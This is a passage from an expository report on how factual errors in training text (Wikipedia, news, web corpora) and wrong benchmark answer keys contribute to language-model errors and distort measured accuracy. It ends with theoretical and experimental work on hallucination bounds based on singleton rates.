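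Comparisons with other reference works also suggest that accuracy varies by subject. A 2008 paper in Reference Services Review put the accuracy of nine Wikipedia entries on history at 80%, against 95–96% for the other encyclopaedias and dictionaries it examined. A 2014 study in PLOS ONE found that Wikipedia's information on drugs was 99.7% accurate compared with a pharmacology textbook. Nine history entries are too few to support strong conclusions about Wikipedia as a whole, and the drug comparison can't reveal mistakes that the textbook shares.

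Health pages can match a textbook and still mislead readers by omission. The PLOS ONE study rated the same drug information as 83.8% complete. Another 2014 article, in the New England Journal of Medicine, examined whether Wikipedia's pages on 22 prescription drugs mentioned recent safety warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration. Editors added the warning to 41% of the pages within two weeks and to another 23% later, but 36% still lacked it after more than a year. A model that learned about a drug from one of those 36% might wrongly deny the risk without repeating a false statement.

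### News stories checked by the people in them

News researchers have long measured errors by asking the people named in a story to check it. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three American newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for mistakes. They found errors in 46%. The journalism researcher Scott Maier later used the method on 14 American newspapers. He sent out 4,800 stories and received 3,287 replies, which reported at least one factual error in 48% of stories.

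For *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012), Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated the survey in 2008 with five regional newspapers in each country. The people named in the stories reported factual errors in 60% of 504 Swiss stories and 52% of 154 Italian ones. Only 15% of the Italians replied, so Porlezza and colleagues treat the Italian result as exploratory. They also warn against concluding that Swiss newspapers are less accurate than American ones, because Swiss sources may be less willing to overlook a mistake.

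Maier's survey also gave a higher figure, 61%, which Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain includes subjective errors, meaning information that is correct but misleading. The surveys are weak evidence for Porlezza and Russ-Mohl's claim that error rates have been rising for more than 70 years, because for factual errors alone, Maier's 48% is almost the same as Charnley's 46%.

The people in a story know things an outside checker would struggle to find out, but they also have an interest in how they appear. In the American survey, the factual errors they reported most often were misquotations (21% of stories) and inaccurate headlines (14.7%). Both are open to dispute, and earlier research found that reporters often insisted their stories were right. Errors in names and dates, which are closer to what factual tests cover, were much rarer, at 3.4% and 2.2% of stories. Numbers were wrong in 12.9%.

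Even so, an independent check found a similar overall rate. Porlezza and colleagues cite a 2009 study of Irish newspapers whose researchers checked 54 items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%).

Errors also clustered in Maier's study of newspaper corrections, contrary to the assumption behind the formula for converting claim rates into article rates. Slate reports that about 69% of 3,600 news sources replied, and that they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. That is about 1.05 errors per story checked. If the errors had been independent, about 65% of the stories would have contained at least one, but only 49% did. The flawed stories averaged 2.1 errors each.

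Because of this clustering, estimating the share of claims that are wrong from the share of articles with errors gives too low a figure. If each story made 30 claims, the formula would convert the 49% of stories with errors into a claim error rate of 2.2%, but dividing the average of 1.05 errors per story by 30 gives 3.5%.

Some errors spread through the news before they enter a model's training text. Porlezza and colleagues describe German research which found that most factual errors in news agency reports were already in the press releases the agencies used. Another German study found that about 90% of agency news was correct, but that newspapers reproduced the errors in the rest instead of correcting them. A wrong date in a local story may enter the training text only once, but the same mistake in an agency report may appear there many times in the same form, which makes a model more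 likely to learn it.

Only 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories in Maier's study, less than 2%, led to a correction. Published corrections are therefore a small and selective sample of newspaper errors, but they have the advantage that the newspaper itself has accepted the mistake.

### What newspaper corrections look like

Three researchers at Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper publisher, sorted 234 of its corrections from 2020 to 2023 by type (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026, *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*).

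| Type of error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 57 | Washington State instead of Oregon |
| Wrong characters with the same sound | 23 | 本田 instead of 本多, both read "Honda" |
| Other wrong word | 41 | "Sales" instead of "operating profit" |
| Wrong number of the right length | 29 | 30 million yen instead of 35 million |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 instead of June 2021 |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | 2 tons instead of 20,000 tons |
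| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Per barrel instead of per gallon |
| Grammatical error | 4 | "11th 1st" instead of "November 1st" |
| Longer phrase | 30 | "Imposed sanctions on Deloitte" instead of "criticized KPMG" |

The homophone errors arise because people type Japanese words phonetically and software sometimes converts them into the wrong characters.

Iwamoto and colleagues then applied the same categories to 620 false answers by language models. Of these, 245 came from a Japanese version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and 375 came from HaluEval, a collection of deliberately induced false answers. Only one of the 620 involved characters with the same sound, a wrong number of digits or a wrong unit, compared with 49 of the 234 newspaper corrections (21%).

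The models' wrong numbers usually had as many digits as the correct ones, and their wrong names were often of the same kind, such as another former prime minister in place of Shinzo Abe. Journalists make that sort of substitution too, so the only wrong names that distinguish human writing are those that sound the same as the correct name.

The contrast could help trace an error's origin. A price per barrel that should be per gallon, or a quantity wrong by a factor of 10,000, looks more like a human slip than a typical hallucination. If a model produces such an error, it would be worth searching the training text for the same mistake. But the model might have made the slip itself, for instance while converting units, and one case in 620 is too few to show how often that happens.

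The absence of such slips is even weaker evidence of how many errors were inherited. The questions in TruthfulQA target misconceptions that many people repeat, and those are rarely typing slips. A misplaced digit usually appears in one article while others give the right number, so a model is unlikely to learn it. The inherited errors that matter most may look just like errors that originate in the model. It would therefore be wrong to assume that inherited errors have the same mix of types as Nikkei's corrections, 21% of which are of these three types, and to infer from one case in 620 that less than 1% of the models' false answers were inherited.

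The comparison is also uneven. HaluEval is in English, where the Japanese typing error cannot occur, and its false answers were deliberately produced. The corrections come from one publisher and include only mistakes that someone noticed and the newspaper chose to correct.

### False statements in a web corpus

None of these studies measures the rate of false statements in a whole web corpus, which mixes news and encyclopaedia articles with shops, forums, advertisements and personal pages. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a study covering more of the web, in which researchers found conflicting evidence in Google's results for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

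That figure is a share of questions, not statements, and one page that disagrees with the rest is enough to create a conflict. If each search had returned ten independent pages, an error rate of 2.8% per page would have produced conflicts for 25% of the questions. Search results are also ranked, so they are not a random sample of the web. The figure leaves out falsehoods that all the pages repeat, because those pages do not conflict.

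When measuring the error rate of a web corpus, judging the claims is harder to deal with than the size of the corpus. A random sample of about 1,100 claims would be enough to estimate a 3% error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however large the corpus. But outside annotators working for Semnani and colleagues spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact, even though software had already gathered the relevant passages and they only had to decide whether Wikipedia contradicted itself. For a claim from the open web, someone would have to find out whether it was true.

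Automated judges make too many mistakes to replace people in this work. The best system that Semnani and colleagues tested would rank a contradicted fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Iwamoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 articles containing 147 of Nikkei's real errors and asked it to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of marked words that were really wrong, was 16.9%. A model that could search for evidence might do much better.

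Developers filter the web pages they collect, so an error rate for the raw web would still not be the rate in a model's training text. They usually discard pages that look like spam, menus or gibberish. Many also score the remaining pages with a classifier, a program trained to recognise text resembling a chosen sample, such as encyclopaedia articles or textbooks. These filters respond to vocabulary, grammar and layout, which can be the same in a false statement as in a true one. For example, changing a skyscraper's 67 floors to 70 would barely affect a page's score.

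Filters may still favour true statements indirectly, since people who write carefully may also check their facts more carefully. Let $e$ be the share of false claims before filtering, and let $k_F$ and $k_T$ be the shares of false and true claims that the filter keeps. The share of false claims afterwards is

$$e' = \frac{e\,k_F}{e\,k_F + (1-e)\,k_T}$$

Suppose 10% of claims are false before filtering. If the filter keeps half of the true claims but only a quarter of the false ones, the share of false claims falls to 5.3%. If it keeps the same proportion of both, the share stays at 10%, even if the remaining text looks cleaner. The share could rise if the filter kept polished but inaccurate marketing copy and removed badly punctuated but accurate forum posts.

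Developers also remove duplicates, which saves computation and makes a model less likely to memorise repeated passages. This affects true and false text alike. If fifty newspapers print the same faulty agency report word for word, deduplication can reduce them to one copy. It removes much less of the repetition of the claim that irrigated agriculture produces 40% of the world's crops, because that claim appears in thousands of documents in different wording.

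Deduplication can also remove the majority that would have taught a model the right answer. Suppose 19 pages contain the same correct sentence about a fact and one page gets the fact wrong, so 5% of the statements are false. If deduplication merges the 19 identical sentences into one, one correct and one false statement remain, and the false share rises to 50%.

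## How wrong answer keys limit and distort measured accuracy

Answer keys also contain human mistakes, which can lower a model's score by marking correct answers wrong or raise it by marking wrong answers correct. How far the score is off depends on how often the key is wrong and how often the model gives the same wrong answer.

### The accuracy formula

Let $k$ be the key error rate, the fraction of questions with a wrong key. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions, and let $m$ be how often it gives the key's wrong answer on the others. Then

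$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-k)\,a + k\,m$$

because a model earns a point either by being right where the key is right or by repeating the key's mistake.

A model can score above 95% on a test with 5% wrong keys if it repeats some of the key's mistakes. For example, a model that gets every correctly keyed question right and repeats 60% of the key's mistakes scores 98%. The ceiling is $1-k$ only when $m$ is near zero. If a model's score $s$ is above $1-k$, then $m$ must be at least $(s-(1-k))/k$. Such a score is evidence that the model learned the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or that it saw the key in training.

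Replacing $m$ with $r$, the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the model gives the true answer, gives the true accuracy. The measured figure exceeds the true one by $k(m-r)$, so it is too low for a model that usually gets these questions right and too high for one that usually repeats the key's mistake.

Suppose two models take a test of 2,000 questions, 100 of which have a wrong key. Both are 98% accurate on the other 1,900.

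| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the key on the 1,900 correctly keyed questions | 1,862 | 1,862 |
| Repeats the key's mistake on the other 100 | 1 | 60 |
| Gives the true answer on those 100 | 98 | At most 40 |
| Measured accuracy | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| True accuracy | 98.0% | At most 95.1% |
| Recorded errors | 137 | 78 |
| Real errors | 40 | At least 98 |

The test ranks the models in the wrong order and misrepresents their errors. Of model A's 137 recorded errors, 98 (72%) are correct answers. Model B repeated 60 of the key's mistakes, and the test marked those answers correct. If model B learned these mistakes from its training text and answered the other 40 wrongly keyed questions correctly, at least 61% of its real errors would come from that text. Anyone who traced only its recorded errors would miss those 60.

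### How many recorded errors the tests cause

The same key does more damage to the error count of a strong model than to that of a weak one. If $m$ is near zero and the model is as accurate on wrongly keyed questions as on the rest, the share of its recorded errors that are really correct answers is

$$\frac{k\,a}{(1-k)(1-a)+k}$$

With 5% wrong keys, this is 10% for a model with 70% accuracy, 31% for one with 90% and 71% for one with 98%.

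The best-known estimate of error rates in answer keys predates current chatbots. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Correcting or removing these labels did not change how the models ranked. However, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that Northcutt and colleagues also found that developers could choose the worse model when using tests with more errors.

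Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up samples from fifteen older tests, most of which leading models had nearly solved. For fourteen of the tests, they compared the average number of errors per model before and after the cleanup. The share of recorded errors that came from flaws in the test ranged from 0% on two sets of program-generated logic puzzles to 93% on SingleEq, a set of simple arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the share was 48%, with the average falling from 10.1 errors to 5.2. About half of the recorded errors on GSM8K were therefore real, although many developers had assumed that the last few percent of errors on such tests were just noise in the labels.

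Most of the faults were in the questions, not the keys. Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of the 3,062 questions in the fourteen samples as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, but corrected the keys of only 26. One problem with a wrong key begins "You had 14 bags" and then asks how many bags there are, but its key was 2, the number of cookies in each bag. One of the flawed questions describes a farm with ten stalls and later refers to its twenty stalls. Once a wrong key is corrected, the model's answer can be regraded. But a contradictory question has no true answer, so an "error" on it should be dropped from the count because it isn't a falsehood that could be traced to the training text.

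### Corrections to two current tests

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. It is more relevant here than a mathematics test because it tests how well a model recalls facts without searching. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduces the set to 1,000 questions in stages and reports the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each stage. The score is an F1 that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

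When they started to check the sources, 1,218 questions remained and Gemini scored 54.0. They removed 145 questions, mostly because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous, and corrected some other keys, which raised the score to 56.5. They then allowed a margin of error for numerical answers, which raised it to 58.4. Under the old rule, an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was marked wrong because the key was 2,111,578. Almost half of the 4.4-point gain therefore came from accepting less exact numbers. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) had already argued more generally that strict scoring can reject reasonable answers that are close enough.

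Finally, Haas and colleagues discarded the easiest questions, and Gemini's score fell back to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original test. A reader who compared only the first and last versions would think the corrections had hardly mattered.

The changes in other models' scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Three models did significantly worse on the new version: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. But Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all got wrong, to keep the test hard. That choice would probably have lowered the scores of GPT-4o and newer Claude models even if every key had been right.

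Selecting hard questions also concentrates wrong keys, because a good model will "fail" most of the questions whose key is wrong. If a test keeps only the questions that a model misses, its key error rate becomes

$$k' = \frac{k(1-m)}{k(1-m)+(1-k)(1-a)}$$

For a model with 90% accuracy and $m$ near zero, selection raises a key error rate of 2% to 17%. Haas and colleagues limited this problem by checking sources after most of the selection. The risk is greater for tests that use this kind of selection without rechecking the keys.

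Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions in many subjects, needed far more correction. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists examine each question, answer and worked solution, and compared the key with repeated attempts by several models. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, often because nobody available had the expertise. One question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. It asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The key was "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware introduces small numerical differences, but in theory the answer is exactly 1.

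Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the question or the worked solution, so the total is not a count of wrong keys. On the text-only questions, the models gained 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points overall and 30 to 40 points on those with a revised question or answer. The ratio of these gains implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had such a revision.

The models' ranking on the full test did not change, but on the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first as its accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. The models had also looked much too confident on the original versions of these questions, partly because some apparent hallucinations were correct answers. Correcting the questions more than halved GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

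### One set of answers scored with three keys

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models repeated the answer key's mistakes, which comparing scores before and after a correction doesn't show. In the test, a model chooses which of a dictionary's senses a word has in a given sentence. One key wrongly assigned "week" the sense of seven days starting on Sunday in a sentence about "the past week", where the word meant any period of seven days.

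They scored the same answers to 4,861 questions with three successive keys: the original, a 2022 revision and their own.

| System | Original key | 2022 key | 2026 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

ConSeC and SANDWiCH are specialised systems trained for this task. SANDWiCH beat both general-purpose models when scored with the original answer key, but it scores about ten points below them with the newest key, even though the systems' answers did not change.

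The last revision changed the key for 211 questions. GPT-5.5 gained a point on 190 of these and lost one on 5. It was wrong under both keys on the other 16. Its $m$ on the 2022 key was therefore 5/211, or 2.4%. Claude Fable 5 gained 177 points and lost 17, so its $m$ was 8%. ConSeC gained 113 and lost 79, so its $m$ was 37%.

We can also check the formula with these counts. If the keys that Philippov and colleagues left unchanged are correct, $k$ is 211/4,861, or 4.3%, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on correctly keyed questions is 95.9%. The formula then gives a measured accuracy of 91.8%, which matches the table.

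An $m$ of 37% shows that a system can share a large part of a key's mistakes. ConSeC may have shared them because it was trained on human-labelled examples that had mistakes of their own. But choosing a sense from a short list is a narrow task, and a system can pick the same wrong sense as the key by chance, so we can't infer the value of $m$ for chatbots on ordinary factual questions from this result.

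### Auditing a key

Checking every answer by hand is too slow for most tests, so auditors usually use models to choose the questions that people examine. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), four language models flagged suspicious labels in fact-checking datasets, and five of the researchers sorted the flagged cases into wrong labels, ambiguous cases and model mistakes. Philippov and colleagues sent 363 questions to three professional lexicographers, who worked independently without knowing which answer was the key. If at least two agreed on a sense, it became the key. The researchers changed 211 keys, confirmed 96 and removed 56 questions.

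Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from educational testing. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven tests, and modelled the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ matches the key as

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(s(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $s$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $c$ is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The parameter $d$ is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. They fitted the curve to each question twice, with $d=1$ and with $d=0$. If $d=0$ fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the key is wrong.

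Excluding questions without a single best answer, 95% of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious had a wrong key. That figure is less independent than it looks, because GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. Land and Bikel reviewed the top-ranked cases by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a key correct when the question had no single best answer.

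A common shortcut is to recheck only the questions a model was marked wrong on. This biases the score in the model's favour, because it can turn recorded errors into correct answers but never the reverse. If an auditor does this for model B in the example above, up to 40 of its 78 recorded errors turn out to be correct answers, and its score rises from 96.1% to as much as 98.1%. Its true accuracy is at most 95.1%, so the audit moves the score further from the truth. Model A, audited the same way, would score 1,961 out of 2,000, compared with 1,962 for model B. An audit of model B alone would also find only 40 of the 100 wrong keys.

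Using several models reduces this bias. An auditor who rechecked every question that either model missed would find at least 99 of the 100 wrong keys, because model A agrees with only one of them. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one model missed, but they call their count of faults a lower bound, since all the models may agree with a wrong key.

The bias also affects the measurements of $m$ from the word-sense test. Philippov and colleagues reviewed a question only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed its key. They were therefore unlikely to find wrong keys that GPT-5.5 agreed with, so the model's $m$ of 2.4% is low partly because of how the questions were selected. The 8% for Claude Fable 5 is more informative because that model came out after the selection, but it may also be too low, since leading models tend to agree with one another. As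 a rough check on the 4,554 unreviewed questions, they compared the keys with the answers of five other model families. All five agreed on an answer different from the key for only 0.35% of the questions, and at least four did for 1.1%. A check by models can't rule out mistakes that the models share with the key. To look for those, people would have to review a random sample of the unflagged questions.

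The main weakness of model-based audits for inherited errors is that models trained on much the same web pages can all have learned the same falsehood. If the answer key contains it too, no model disagrees with the key, so nobody checks the question. If the key is right, the models' shared mistake makes the key look wrong. Land and Bikel probably saw something similar with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and checked. Their method flagged six of its 165 questions, apparently because the strongest models had converged on a plausible wrong answer. They assumed that the experts' keys were right, but warn that auditors cannot tell this case from a wrong key by the pattern of answers alone.

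Human auditors also make mistakes. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with an earlier expert review of 100 of the same mathematics questions, the two disagreed on only one question, where the expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Some of the highest published error rates come from relabeling data to answer a different question. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported that 23% of labels were wrong in a dataset of opinions about various topics, 32% in one of political and social stances, and 49% in one of hate speech. The original annotators had judged single posts, but for the first two datasets Xiao and colleagues used other posts by the same person to judge what that person believed. A label they counted as wrong could therefore still be a fair reading of the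 single post. The hate-speech figure comes from only 76 posts, which they had chosen because the original annotators disagreed about them. None of these rates should be used as $k$ for a test of facts.

### Errors copied from one test to another

Developers often build new tests from old ones and copy any wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel found several in GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. In one problem, two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but GSM8K's key was 150, apparently because its worked solution had one neighbour eating only one apple a day. GSM-MC kept 150 as the key and took its wrong options from other models' mistakes, so 240 isn't among the choices and no model can answer correctly.

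Converting a question to multiple choice can also introduce an error into the answer key. A calculus problem about a hawk that drops its prey originally had the correct answer, 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned it into a question with ten options and changed the key to 198.7 metres, although 209.1 was still one of the options. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell a good response from a bad one, then reused the question and its wrong key. It asks models to choose between a response that gives 198.7 and one that gives 202.7, and marks the first as correct, though both are wrong.

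Because of this copying, two tests that agree are not always independent evidence. A model that fails the apple problem on both GSM8K and GSM-MC has two recorded errors caused by a single mistake made in 2021 or earlier. Someone who saw both results might wrongly conclude that the model had a stable false belief and look for its source in the training text.

Models may also have learned a test's wrong answers if the test or its source has been public for some time. Land and Bikel looked for this in six reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. On questions about which response is better, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the keys that the audit had flagged as wrong, while the others matched 38%. Skywork was trained on 40 million pairs of responses drawn from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have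 tuned it too closely to those tests. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the pairs themselves are not public. In either case, the model's high $m$ raises its score without making it more accurate.

### Fallible verifiers

Some tests replace the human key with an automatic one. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) asks models how a program's running time and memory use grow with input size. Another program produces the key by running the code on larger and larger inputs and fitting a curve to the measurements. In samples of 125, this key matched human labels 84% of the time for running time and 82% for memory. If the human labels were all correct, a perfect model would score only about 84% and 82%, though a model that had learned the key-making program's errors could score higher.

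The step that compares an answer with the key can fail too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examined a language model's mathematical answers that an earlier project had marked as incorrect. It excluded 16.4% of them, partly because the earlier check had not recognised correct answers written in a different form. Training examples can be worse than test keys. In the same study, 62% of 600 sampled training examples for writing database queries needed correction.

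Agreement between two automatic judges doesn't guarantee a correct label either. The factual part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, includes only responses that two language models independently gave the same label. Land and Bikel's method still flagged 10% of the questions in that part.

The usual verifier for factual questions is a reference work or a web search. As with the Wikipedia-based test by Calderon and colleagues, the test then marks as correct any mistake that the model learned from the same source. Suppose a test takes its key for 1,000 facts from Wikipedia, which is wrong about 20 of them. A model trained on Wikipedia repeats 16 of those mistakes and gets the other 4 right. It also misses 49 of the remaining 980 questions. The test records 53 errors, which are the 49 real ones and the 4 correct answers marked wrong. The model actually made 65 errors, and as many as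 16 of them (25%) were inherited from Wikipedia. The test recorded none of those 16, so a study that traced only the recorded errors would find none inherited from Wikipedia's mistakes.

The numbers are invented, and no study seems to have measured this effect directly, but the conditions for it are common. Many of the supporting pages for answers in SimpleQA Verified come from encyclopaedias, which Haas and colleagues regard as a sign of quality. They also report that models with a search tool score almost perfectly on the test. This shows that the keys agree with information on the web, which may itself be wrong. Their check for conflicting sources would miss a false date that one site had copied from another.

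To find errors of this kind, an auditor would have to check answers that match the key against sources closer to the facts, such as a birth register or the original scientific paper. The sample would need to be fairly large. In the Wikipedia example, 16 of the model's 947 matching answers are wrong (1.7%), so a random sample of 200 would contain only about three of these errors.

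## The errors a model makes even when its training text is correct

Estimating the inherited share requires a rough idea of how many errors a model would make if it were trained only on correct text. Nobody has a web-sized corpus without errors, so nobody can measure this for a commercial chatbot. Kalai and colleagues instead assumed that every statement in the training text is true, and proved that a model that fits such text well must still produce falsehoods at a certain rate. Their theorem extends one from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to cover questions and the answer "I don't know".

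### Generating answers and checking them

The proof divides all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. The training text contains nothing from $E$. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to $E$.

A model makes no false statements if it always answers "I don't know", or if it only recites training documents that are all correct. But both kinds of model are poor approximations of the distribution the text came from, and training is meant to produce a good approximation.

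Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a simpler task that they call "Is-It-Valid". A classifier sees a text that is equally likely to be a valid one from the training distribution or a randomly chosen error, and has to decide which it is. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of texts that it classifies wrongly, then

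$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The looser requirement here is that texts above the probability threshold make up the same share of the model's output as of the training distribution, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two shares. Training tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the model gave these texts too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probability would improve the fit.

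The factor of 2 arises in each of the two ways the classifier can fail. It may accept an error because the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. Each error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the classification test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The classifier may also reject valid texts because the model gives each of them a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. If the rejected texts make up 10% of the training distribution, they make up 5% of the test. A calibrated model must still generate texts at or below that threshold 10% of the time. When possible errors far outnumber valid texts, nearly all of that 10% must be errors.

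### Birthdays and the singleton rate

The bound is strongest for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new numbers, but it can't work out a person's birthday if the corpus never mentions it. The classifier can only guess on such questions, and it gets half of them wrong. Because the bound is twice the classifier's error rate, the model's error rate is at least about the probability that a question concerns someone whose birthday is missing from the text.

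We can estimate the probability that a new statement concerns a fact missing from the corpus by counting the facts that appear exactly once, called singletons or monofacts. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements about 300 people, of whom 200 appear once and 100 appear eight times each. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not mention that person. The next statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. It equals the singleton rate, which is the number of singletons divided by the number of statements (200/1,000), not the number of people.

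If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, and questions follow the same distribution as the text, about 20% of the questions will concern someone whose birthday is not in the text. A guess at one of those birthdays will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model, one that has had no post-training, to err on at least 20% of birthday facts.

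A model could reproduce all 300 birthdays in the example correctly and still err 20% of the time by making up dates for people whose birthdays the text omits. The errors therefore need not concern the people who appear once. A test limited to famous people would reveal far fewer of these fabrications.

The full theorem subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate $\text{sr}$. With at least 99% probability,

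$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$ and $N$ is the number of training statements. The first correction accounts for there being only a limited number of wrong answers, and it comes to about half a percentage point for birthdays. The second covers sampling error and shrinks as the text grows. The third is the calibration error.

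With a million birthday statements, the sampling correction is 11.8 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees only that the error rate is at least 7.7%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 million statements, that minimum rises to 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that errs at almost exactly the singleton rate when $N$ is large, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

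### Adding false statements to the text

These errors arise without any falsehoods in the training text, so a high error rate is not evidence that the text is faulty. It may only mean that the questions concern things people rarely write about. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch. If half of all such posts appear exactly once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

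The singleton rate also doesn't account for every kind of hallucination by models trained on correct text. References to published articles usually appear many times, on authors' CVs, on institutional websites and in several indexes, so few should be missing from a large corpus. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent them. Models have often invented references anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason.

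Kalai and colleagues discuss errors copied from the training text only informally, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and expect them to increase a model's total errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accounts for false training statements formally and concludes that they leave a minimum risk of hallucination even with unlimited data. Scattered errors matter less because they seldom outnumber correct statements of the same fact.

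A model's fabrication rate and the error rate of its training text can't be added to get its total error rate, because the model repeats errors from the text only when it isn't fabricating. Suppose 5% of the birthday statements in the text are false. If a model fabricates 20% of the time and otherwise repeats the text's true and false statements in their original proportions, it repeats a falsehood in 0.8 × 5% = 4% of its statements. Its total error rate is 24%, not 25%, and 4/24 of its errors, or about 17%, come from the text.

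The overlap may be larger in practice, because models often fail to recall facts that the text contains. Suppose a model would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong if its text were correct. The actual text contains falsehoods about 50 of the questions, and the model repeats them all. If 30 of those 50 are among the 200 it would have got wrong anyway, it makes 220 errors. Assuming it would otherwise have given different wrong answers to those 30, all 50 errors are inherited, which is 23% of the total. But correcting the text would remove only 20 errors, or 9%. The inherited share can therefore overstate how much a developer would gain from correcting the text.

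### Experiments with the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 true records listing a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 new records. The share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%.

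The slope is half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest, but this does not contradict the theorem, because the models' calibration also got worse as the singleton rate rose. Some of the increase may instead occur because a bigram model can join the first half of one film's record to the second half of another's, and a corpus with few repeated records contains more different films to mix up.

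Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two each from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on synthetic biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when the rate was lower. The size of the effect varied too much between models and datasets for Miao and Kearns to turn the bound into an equation. The singleton rate of a commercial corpus, even if someone measured it, would not reliably predict how often a chatbot trained on that corpus would err.

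Repeating some of the true examples also changed the error rate. When Miao and Kearns showed the smallest T5 model 5% of its training examples ten times each near the end of training, its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples, so it generated uncertain ones less often. The GPT-2 models hallucinated more after late repetition, and early repetition reduced their rate by only 8–10%. Every training statement in these experiments was true, so the 40% drop did not come from removing falsehoods. A developer who removes errors from a corpus and also changes how often its facts appear could easily attribute a lower error rate to the wrong change.

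### How realistic the assumptions are

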